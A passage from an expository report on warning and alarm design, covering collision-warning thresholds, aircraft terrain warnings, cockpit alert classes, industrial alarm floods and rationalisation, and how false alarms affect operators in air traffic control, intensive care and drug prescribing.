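The time needed grows with the closing speed, so no fixed warning time suits every speed. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004), a review for the US Department of Transportation, mentions a proposal to warn about five seconds before impact, because drivers tend to begin braking at four. In town, at 15 metres per second, the formula gives 2.75 seconds, so a five-second rule would sound the warning about 34 metres too soon.

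When a car follows another at the same speed and the leader brakes, a follower who brakes equally hard needs only a gap equal to the distance covered during the reaction time, which is 46.5 metres at 31 metres per second. A driver who stays one second behind is only 31 metres away, so a warning based on the gap would sound for much of a motorway trip, even though nothing had gone wrong. A warning based only on closing speed would not sound until the leader slowed. In a field test that Smith and Zhang describe, General Motors used the gap for a milder caution and kept the urgent warning for cases where the driver had to brake.

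The assumed braking rate works as the threshold. A designer who assumes that drivers brake hard can warn late, and one who assumes gentle braking must warn early. Smith and Zhang cite rates of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.4 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds they give these warning points for the stopped car:

| Assumed braking | Distance at 31 m/s | Time before impact |
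|---|---|---|
| 0.75 g | 112 m | 3.6 s |
| 0.55 g | 136 m | 4.4 s |
| 0.4 g | 169 m | 5.5 s |

The first rate comes from an early American proposal. Smith and Zhang consider it close to the physical maximum and better suited to making crashes less severe than to preventing them. On a test track, drivers told to brake hard at the last moment averaged 0.54 g in the most severe condition. A later public algorithm used 0.55 g, based on simulations that applied signal detection theory by comparing hits and false alarms across many settings.

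An experiment by Lee and colleagues in 2002, which the review also describes, compared the two extremes. The early warning, at 0.4 g, reduced collisions by 80.7%, and the late one, at 0.75 g, by 50%. The reductions in collision energy were much closer, at 90.6% and 87.5%, so many of the crashes that the late warning failed to prevent must have been mild. The early warning did better on both measures, but the experiment was built around emergencies, so it can't show how that warning affects ordinary driving.

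An attentive driver travelling at 31 metres per second sees the stopped car from far away and plans to brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, which takes 160 metres. A system that assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared would warn at 127 metres. By then this driver has been braking for 33 metres, so the system can stay silent because the brake pedal is already down. A system that assumes 4 metres per second squared would warn at 167 metres, just before the driver was going to brake anyway, so for this driver the warning is a nuisance alert. Earlier warnings reach more drivers who can already see the hazard but have not yet acted on it.

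An earlier alert also relies on a less certain prediction. In the MIT thesis *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, Jones points out that an early alert may be unnecessary because the situation changes before the hazard becomes a threat. A stopped car may move off, or the approaching driver may change lanes. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, Lees and Lee call these unnecessary alarms, because the algorithm classifies the situation as hazardous but the driver does not.

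Differences in drivers' reaction times make it even harder to choose a single threshold. When researchers put a yellow foam obstacle just over the crest of a hill, half the drivers reached the brake within about a second and 95% within about 1.5 seconds. Allowing 1.5 seconds would therefore be enough for nearly all of them, but a driver who is reading a message may need longer. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to brake after the warning at 127 metres has 49 metres left for braking and hits the stopped car at about 69 km/h. Setting the threshold for that driver adds 31 metres to the warning distance for everyone.

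Slippery roads are another reason to alert earlier, since cars need more room on ice. In one pilot test, engineers had the system infer the road's grip from the temperature and the windscreen wipers. Cold air and moving wipers are weak evidence of ice, and Smith and Zhang report that using them this way contributed to an almost threefold rise in nuisance alerts.

A more promising remedy is to measure what the driver is doing. Smith and Zhang's project aimed to delay the warning for a driver who was watching the road and advance it for one who was not. Because an alert's usefulness depends on the driver's attention, this approach could in principle reduce both late warnings and nuisance alerts, but only if the measurements are reliable. Many blind-spot warnings use the indicator to judge whether the driver intends to change lanes, but in a study of everyday driving people signalled only 44%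 of their lane changes.

### Ground proximity warnings in aircraft

Aviation has the longest record of what better sensing can do. In controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew unknowingly flies an airworthy aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Before the first warning systems, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 such fatal accidents a year.

The ground proximity warning system of the 1970s used a radar altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. A computer tracked how fast that height was changing and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was sinking, or the ground rising, too quickly for its height. The combinations of height and rate that set off the alarm are two-dimensional thresholds called envelopes. A former certification engineer, writing for the International Federation of Airworthiness, recalls that defining and refining them took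 a huge amount of work from the 1970s on.

The basic system's sensor pointed down, and no choice of envelope could make up for that. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the system had little or no ability to look ahead, so it gave little warning of steeply rising ground. Slowly rising ground beneath the aircraft may lead to a ridge that it will clear easily or to a cliff that it will not. An envelope sensitive enough to warn of the cliff in time would also trigger alerts on normal approaches over hills, while a more tolerant one would trigger them too late at the cliff. With wheels and flaps down, an aircraft is expected to get closer to the ground, so the system had to suppress alerts about it and could miss an aircraft that was about to come down short of the runway.

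Even so, *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) concluded from accident data and pilots' reports that the warning system and another that alerted air traffic controllers had dramatically reduced accidents. False and nuisance alarms continued, but the paper found no evidence that they had caused an accident. It attributed the success partly to the alarms' persistence and partly to suitable triggering criteria.

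The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required ground proximity warning systems on large airliners from 1974. In 1978, it extended the rule to smaller jets but let their operators choose a device that called out the altitude at fixed heights, whether or not there was any danger. These callouts may remind a pilot to look at the instruments, but they come on every approach and so cannot distinguish a safe one from a dangerous one. As an alarm, the device has a d' of zero. According to the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), later studies found the ground proximity system superior because it warned only when necessary and gave the most warning time with few unwanted alarms. In 1992, the FAA required it on all turbine aircraft with ten or more passenger seats.

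In December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali in Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft carried the required warning system, but the warning came too late for the crew to clear the mountain. An enhanced version appeared the following year. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and compares its path with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, and can therefore detect a mountain ahead while the ground below is still flat. According to Hansman's lecture, the enhanced system gives about 45 seconds' notice with its first caution and about 22 with its command to pull up. At 250 knots, an aircraft travels about 5.8 and 2.8 kilometres in those times.

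The map also includes the runways, so the system can stay active during a landing without sounding at every airport. One software upgrade shows how this reduces both false alarms and missed alerts. FlightGlobal reports that the upgrade cut false alarms caused by noise in the satellite signal and extended protection to a quarter of a mile from the runway, where previously it had stopped one nautical mile away. A Mexicana Airbus A319 without the upgrade clipped power lines 0.6 miles from the runway at Zacatecas, and its crew got no alert.

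Most terrain alerts were still false after sensing improved. The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimated that British crews could expect about 26 alerts per million flights, and that false alerts were seven times as frequent as genuine ones. If that ratio applies to the 26, about 23 are false and three are genuine. A false alert on one flight in 44,000 is rare, but when an alert sounds, the chance that it is genuine is still only one in eight. The regulator worried that crews would respond more slowly as a result.

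Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who led the development of both generations of the system, did not dispute the figure. Honeywell's own data from 500,000 flights in 2005 suggested as many as 60 warnings per million departures. He attributed about two-thirds of the unwanted ones to errors in the database, and others to pressure altimeters and faulty sensors. The map let the new system detect terrain that the old one missed, but it also introduced a new kind of error. Bateman argued that updates and satellite-based altitude would remove most of the unwanted warnings. He was defending his own product, but he listed specific causes that airlines could check.

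Some aircraft fly so low that any terrain threshold is useless. A crop-spraying operator told the American regulator that his aircraft worked within 50 feet of the ground and would set off the alarm continuously. In 2000, when the regulator required the enhanced system on turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats, it exempted such flights.

It had based that rule partly on two studies in which a government research centre examined accidents between 1985 and 1995. The centre concluded that the enhanced system could have prevented 95 to 100% of them. This is strong evidence that the equipment would have given enough warning, but it is an optimistic forecast of lives saved, because prevention also depends on crews acting on the alarm, which the captain at Rochester did not do. Studying only accidents also leaves out the false alarms on all the other flights.

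The decline in accidents that followed is harder to attribute. Fatal accidents of this kind among large passenger aircraft fell from 3.5 a year to about two by the mid-1970s. *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Ground Proximity Warning Systems (GPWS)*, from the American business aviation association NBAA, also reports an exceptionally good record for large jets in US airspace after the 1974 mandate. That record excludes smaller aircraft and crashes abroad, such as the one at Cali, which involved an American airliner with the required equipment. One of the two studies behind the 2000 rule counted 44 such accidents in private and corporate flying alone, 33 of them in turboprops. The regulator had at first left turboprops out because it thought their pilots could climb away quickly.

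Several other things changed over the same years. Some airlines had installed the first system before the law required it, which makes it harder to compare results before and after the law. Controllers got their own low-altitude warning on radar, and the 1982 paper's finding covers both systems together. Navigation and crew training improved too. The enhanced system also displayed a map of the surrounding terrain in the cockpit, and crews who could see it might turn away well before any alert, according to the government studies. The map, which pilots could consult at any time and which required no alert threshold, may therefore explain some of the later improvement.

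## How an alert is presented: urgency, sense, timing and number

A pilot can look at a terrain map in a spare moment, but an alert has to interrupt whatever the pilot is doing. The designer must decide how forcefully the alert should interrupt, through which sense and in what words. The designer must also plan for forty other readings crossing their alert thresholds in the same minute.

### Warning, caution and advisory

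From 1977, the American certification rule for large aircraft prescribed coloured lights for alerts. The FAA replaced it in 2010 because systems that combine lights, sounds, vibration and written messages alert crews more effectively. The current text, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011 and sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act:

| Class | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour | Senses |
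|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | at once | at once | red | at least two |
| Caution | at once | later | amber or yellow | at least two |
| Advisory | but not at once | perhaps later | any except red or green | usually sight alone |

Green is unavailable for alerts because it usually means that all is normal. "Advisory" here refers only to the least urgent class of alert, but a device that gives only red warnings is still an advisory system.

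Alert classes depend on urgency rather than severity, so a slow fuel leak that will matter in three hours could be a caution. An alert can also move up a class as time runs out. For example, the enhanced ground proximity system can follow its caution with a command to pull up.

The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which advises manufacturers on meeting the rule, shows why alerting only one sense is not enough. A pilot looking through a head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the windscreen, is focused on the far distance and may not notice a light on the instrument panel. Crews may also stop reacting to red and amber if they see them everywhere, according to the same guidance. The rule therefore limits the use of those colours for anything other than alerts, although weather radar and terrain maps may use them.

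### Holding alerts back and silencing them

Aircraft designers can inhibit an alert, which prevents it from appearing, or let the crew suppress one that has already begun. The FAA guidance recommends inhibiting an alert if it could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, if it gives unnecessary information, or if a single higher-level alert can replace several that follow from one fault. The system may inhibit an alert automatically, as with engine fire alerts on takeoff, or the crew may do so by hand. For example, pilots who plan to land with an unusual flap setting can inhibit the configuration alert it would trigger, and the flight deck must then show clearly that the alert is inhibited.

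Pilots can normally silence a warning or caution once they have acknowledged it. Some tones, such as the stall warning, should continue until the danger ends, unless the noise stops the crew from dealing with the danger. A faulty alert that will not stop is also dangerous, so the rule requires a way to silence it that a pilot could not operate by accident or out of habit. The FAA does not accept pulling a circuit breaker as the main method.

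The guidance also calls for only one sound at a time, with time-critical warnings first, then other warnings, cautions and advisories. A more urgent sound may interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response. The interrupted sound can return afterwards if its cause remains.

### Sight, sound and touch

A written message can hold detail and stay on the screen until somebody has time to read it, but only a person looking at the screen will see it. A sound reaches people wherever they are looking, though speech and other alarms can mask it. Vibration carries little detail, but the designer can put it where the person has to respond, as with a stall warning that shakes the control column.

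*A Comparison of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Warnings for Rear-End Collision Prevention in Simulated Driving* (Scott and Gray, 2008) tested the three kinds of warning on 16 drivers. Each warning came either three or five seconds before a predicted collision. On average, drivers braked soonest after a vibration, and significantly sooner than after a visual warning or no warning. That favours touch where the hazard is always the same and the response is always to brake. A cockpit crew, however, must first find out which of many systems has failed, which a vibration can't indicate.

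### Naming the state or commanding the action

Most cockpit messages describe a condition. The US Department of Transportation (2013) lists three elements for such a message: the system (HYD, for hydraulics), the part or location (L, for left) and what is wrong with it (FAIL). The message leads the crew to a checklist of actions. A terrain warning is a command to pull up, because the crew has no time for a checklist when the ground is 20 seconds away. A collision-avoidance display may likewise show the required manoeuvre as a graphic.

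A command saves the operator from working out what to do, but it also removes the easiest way to catch a mistake. A driver who hears "traffic ahead" on an empty road knows the machine is wrong, but one who hears "brake" has to guess what it might have detected.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status displays, which show pilots the icing condition, with command displays, which show them what to do about it. They used icing because ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite control movements. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches, nine pilots with no aid, nine with the status display and nine with the command display. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.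 Sarter and Schroeder preferred the status display unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Nine pilots per group is a small sample, but the result fits the suspicion of Onnasch and colleagues that the drawbacks of automation begin when it helps to choose the action. The result is a weaker argument against terrain commands such as "pull up", because a needless climb usually does little harm, whereas the wrong response to ice can cause a crash. A designer can therefore accept more wrong commands about terrain than about icing.

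### Showing how sure the machine is

A designer can use more than one threshold. The fire detector described earlier could show yellow at a reading of 110, amber at 120 and red at 130, which would tell the crew how likely a fire is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a likelihood display of this kind in 1988. Their participants did a tracking task while judging from four numbers whether a signal was present, and a simulated monitor alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

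Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, asked whether more levels help more. In a simulated chemical plant, 44 students calculated orders while a machine checked containers, 30 in every 100 of which were faulty. They had to decide whether to repair each container with nothing but the machine's signal to go on. All three versions of the machine were equally sensitive and gave an alert for 68 containers in 100. They differed only in how many levels they used, counting green for "ok" as one:

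| Version | Alert | Times given | Share true | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three alert levels than with two, and fewer still with four. The gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs, while the number of missed faults did not differ significantly. With four levels, students treated yellow almost exactly like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a plain red alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

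The same Berlin laboratory then tested a stricter alarm with 60 students. By design, it missed more faults than the other alarms, yet the students who used it missed the fewest overall. The counts in the table suggest why. An alarm that sounds only for red and amber cases flags about 23 of the 30 faulty containers, so a student who obeys it every time misses about seven. The low-threshold alarm flags 29, but a student who acts on 38 of its 68 alerts, unable to tell which are true, will catch only about 16 faults and miss about 14.

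This advantage depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. The students lost two points for a missed fault and two for a needless repair, so it made sense to ignore any alert that was less than 50% likely to be true. If the penalty for a missed fault were ten times as large, even the yellow alerts would be worth acting on, so the stricter alarm suits quality control better than engine-fire detection.

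Other experiments found no benefit from extra levels. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found none for cockpit traffic alerts. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, reports three experiments in which people did about as well with a plain yes-or-no aid as with graded judgments. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) had people judge whether a pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They varied whether the aid expressed its confidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a rating, a phrase, or a phrase with a graphic. Performance was similar with all five formats and well below what an ideal combination of the person's and the aid's judgments would have achieved.

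Unlike the students in Berlin, who had no evidence except the alert, people here could see the dots for themselves. They had trouble combining the aid's evidence with their own, and a finer scale doesn't help much with that. Extra levels are therefore most promising where the operator cannot check the alert.

### Alarm floods

All these experiments concern one alert at a time, but in an industrial plant a single fault can set off hundreds. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor, while a light on the panel suggested that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A shift supervisor told the presidential commission on the accident that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. The alarm printer fell more than two hours behind, and one operator testified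 that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The commission concluded that designers had paid little attention to how people and machines interact in a fast-changing accident.

*Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, describes how a thunderstorm in July 1994 disturbed the whole refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, and staff shut down every unit but one. A low-level alarm in that unit led to several valves closing. One failed to reopen, although the control room display showed it open, and liquid filled vessels that could no longer drain. In the last 11 minutes before about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, two operators faced 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. According to Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000), the accident injured 26 people and the fires burned for two days.

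*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings, along with poor maintenance, an unassessed modification to the plant and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The screens also gave no overview of the process, which may have mattered as much as the number of alarms. In both accidents, the display misled the operators about the position of one valve. Fewer alarms would not have corrected that error, but an overview showing more liquid entering the unit than leaving it might have.

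### How many alarms an operator can handle

Two documents now set the usual targets for industrial control rooms. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, first published in 1999, and ISA-18.2 is an American standard of 2009. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines figures from the 2013 edition of the guide and the 2016 edition of the standard. (The guide has since reached a fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).)

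| Measure, per operator's console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. In the last minutes before the Milford Haven refinery explosion, alarms arrived at about 25 times the rate that marks the start of a flood.

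The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. But a console can meet this average and still overwhelm the operator. If it produces 144 alarms in half an hour and none for the rest of the day, it has averaged one every ten minutes, so the peak rate and the time in flood need their own targets. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the figures rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write the documents. They are a sensible starting point, but a small plant or a different industry has to adjust them.

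Meeting the targets can mean cutting alarms to a tenth of their former number, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). In this process, called alarm rationalisation, a team that includes operators and engineers asks what the operator should do about each alarm. A signal that requires no action is not an alarm and belongs in a log or on an ordinary display. One lesson that the IChemE, the British chemical engineers' institution, drew from Milford Haven was to document the response to every alarm.

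The team then groups alarms that share a cause. A failed pump may produce low flow, low pressure and a falling level, but the operator only needs to know about the pump. A survey for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, similarly recommended alarms for conditions rather than for individual measurements. Next, the team suppresses alarms according to the state of the plant, so that a pump under maintenance doesn't set off a low-flow alarm. A "high" alarm can also disappear once the "very high" one has sounded. Finally, the team ranks the remaining alarms, aiming for about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because a ranking that gives half the alarms high priority doesn't help the operator when many sound at once.

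A full review takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may begin with the few alarms that repeat most often. The team can replay the past month's alarms under the proposed rules to see how many would have sounded. Larger redesigns also require a hazard analysis, because removing the wrong alarm leaves a hazard without a warning.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested alarm rationalisation in a simulated formaldehyde plant, mostly with chemical engineering students. One group of 22 worked without it and another of 23 with it. Error rates did not differ in two scenarios with few alarms. In the third, a cooling fault caused a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Significantly fewer of those with rationalised alarms failed. The paper treats their longer response times as a drawback, but for this scenario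 it defines response time as how long the operator kept the temperature under control, so longer is better. It also reports higher accuracy for the group without rationalisation, but it calculates accuracy as a squared error, so a higher figure may be worse.

The evidence is encouraging but not strong. Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The result for errors (p = 0.034) was among the weaker ones.

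## How operators respond when many alerts are false

Even after a plant has removed its useless alarms, some of the rest will be false, and operators learn how many to expect. When they expect many, they respond to all alerts, including true ones, more slowly, less often or not at all. This is called the "cry wolf" effect. At one American air traffic facility, somebody had even muffled the loudspeaker of a low-altitude warning with paper and masking tape, according to *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007).

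### Matching responses to the odds

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured the effect in 138 students, who did a demanding manual task while alarms interrupted them. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate roughly to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

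Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose that 25 alarms in 100 are true and the operator answers 25 at random. About six of those will be true, so the operator misses 19 real problems and makes 19 needless responses, 38 errors in all. Ignoring every alarm would produce only 25 errors, all of them misses. Answering every alarm would produce 75, all of them needless responses, so it is the best policy if a miss does more than three times as much harm as a needless response. Random matching is never better than both of these policies.

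If operators can check for the hazard, a low response rate does not by itself show that false alarms have done harm. Answering only a quarter of the alarms is ideal if those are exactly the ones that signal a real hazard.

### Compliance and reliance

Response rates measure only compliance, but false alarms could also affect reliance. The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction, and in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler treat the independence of the two as an open question. In principle, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. A false alarm from burnt toast, for example, is no evidence that a smoke detector would miss a fire.

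Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal paper in 2007, tested whether people keep compliance and reliance separate. Thirty-two students each used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alert, a second had a spoken alert that was always correct, a third had one that caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

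Both faulty aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials (60%), but they made opposite errors. The aid prone to false alarms gave 72 alerts, of which 40 were true, and it was always correct when silent. The aid prone to misses was correct every time it gave an alert, but 40 of its 72 silences were correct.

| Aid | Average time to report a failure | Time to respond to a true alert | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
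| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses did not harm compliance, since students responded to the miss-prone aid's few alerts as fast as to the perfect aid's. They also watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms complied less. They took about four times as long to respond to a true alert, apparently because they checked the gauge first, and they were worse at detecting failures than the group with no aid.

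False alarms also reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any alert or failure, when students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to look at the gauge. Their error averaged 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and between 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The difference between the false-alarm-prone and perfect aids was statistically significant, but the difference between the two faulty aids was not.

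Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. This aid interrupted the students 72 times, compared with 40 for the perfect one. A false alarm is also obvious at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed for some time, so students may have decided that the aid was simply bad. Or they may have been looking at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert quickly, but then they should have responded faster than they did.

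The experiment shows that false alarms can cause harm, but it had only about eight students in each group and gave false alarms in four out of five safe trials, so it is a poor guide to how much harm to expect from a typical product. In the cockpit experiments in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, more false traffic alerts also lowered compliance, but the pilots did better on their other task. False alarms therefore do not always make people watch more closely when there is no alert.

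### Is a poor aid worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon asked in a 2007 review how often an aid has to be right to be worth having. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one 1 if people did significantly better with the aid than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant, though a few cases scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all its judgments that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%. This is the source of the rule of thumb that an aid below about 70% can be worse than none.

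In *Separation Management*, a 2012 report for the FAA, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of statistical significance. They estimated a crossover of 65% from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossover to estimate. One visual-search study found large benefits from an aid that was right only 67% of the time. In all the studies, people could see the raw evidence themselves, so the estimate does not apply to hazards that only the machine can detect.

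Overall reliability is also a poor guide to the accuracy of alerts for rare hazards. The detector in the earlier example was right 99% of the time, yet only 9% of its alerts were true. Rein and colleagues met this problem when they assessed the conflict probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above their 65% threshold if they counted every time it was correctly silent, and below it if they counted none of those times. They found no reliable relation between the share of alerts that were true and how much an aid helped.

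The type of error also matters. Both faulty aids in the student experiment were 60% reliable, but only the one prone to false alarms made detection significantly worse than having no aid. The 70% figure is a useful warning that a poor aid can burden someone who could do the job without it, but it is not a sound minimum reliability standard for a real system.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

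Air traffic controllers get an alert when two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow, which is called a loss of separation. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, used radar records to study 495 of these alerts and judged 45% of them false, with a range of 28 to 58% across control centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that their controllers ignored more true alerts or responded later, as would be expected if they were tired of false alerts. A conference paper on the same work, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that more false alerts did not go with more losses of separation. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

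Allendoerfer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in radar data and voice recordings from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts in the centres that handle cruising traffic and 44% in facilities around airports. None of the cases without a response involved an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft get too close. When controllers did act, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance or unnecessary alerts.

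It gives the example of two aircraft heading towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn 20 degrees in 12 seconds. The alert algorithm projects their present courses and predicts a conflict, but a controller who knows about the turn can see why the alert went off and why it doesn't matter.

A nuisance alert of this kind may do less harm than a false alarm with no visible cause. The nuisance alert confirms that the system has detected both aircraft, so it gives the controller no reason to doubt the equipment. The controller can also learn which situations produce such alerts, and will still take notice of one that doesn't fit the pattern. The students in the gauge experiment heard only a voice saying "one", so they had to read the gauge to tell whether an alarm was false.

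But even an alert that the controller understands is an interruption. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms, but Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because such alerts might desensitise controllers. The FAA had asked for the Allendoerfer study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

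Neither set of findings rules out a small but serious risk, because a few hundred alerts may not include even one where neglect would have mattered. The controllers were also watching the traffic themselves, so the alert was a second check. Wickens and colleagues did find a problem with conflicts that were hard to visualise, where controllers relied on the system more but complied with it less. They suggested modifying the system for those conflicts.

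*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, and experts classified 313 of them as false. According to the paper, controllers may come to disregard such alerts, but the two true alerts are too few to show whether they did.

### Alarms in intensive care

A controller often knows what caused an alert, but an intensive-care nurse may be looking after another patient when a monitor sounds and may not know why. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored all the monitor data for 461 adults in intensive care. Over 31 days the monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, many of them silent messages on the screen. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.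 Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

Hospital staff call the result alarm fatigue, which can mean feeling worn down by alarms or no longer responding to them. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of alarms in the operating room. Like the controllers' response rates, that figure does not show how many of the unanswered alarms needed a response.

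*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in the alarm fatigue they reported between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fatigue simply builds up with exposure, because a survey this small could easily miss a difference.

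### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing software records how doctors respond to each alert, so override rates are easy to obtain. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. It warns that overriding can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

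The override rate doesn't show whether doctors are overriding alerts that matter. Suppose 10 alerts in 100 matter to the patient. A doctor who reads them all, acts on those 10 and overrides the rest has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who overrides 90 at random has the same rate but misses, on average, nine of the 10 that matter.

Many overrides are justified. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts from one hospital's software were correct in content but many were not relevant to the patient. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital. It also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record, and the only sensible response then was to dismiss it.

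Doctors' stated reasons help to separate the two kinds of override. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. They said they would repeat the measurement in 283 of those cases, review the chart in 188, and talk to the patient in 179. Checking a high reading before changing a prescription is reasonable, so many of these overrides postponed a decision rather than rejecting the advice. But a doctor in a hurry can also select "will review chart" just to close the window, and only the later record would show whether the review took place.

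If overrides vary with what the doctor knows about the patient, that also suggests they aren't reflexive. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 4% (37 of 949) when the patient had not. They seem to have taken earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug, though it doesn't prove that another course would be safe. The study of allergy alerts similarly identifies false alerts by looking for evidence that the patient tolerates the drug.

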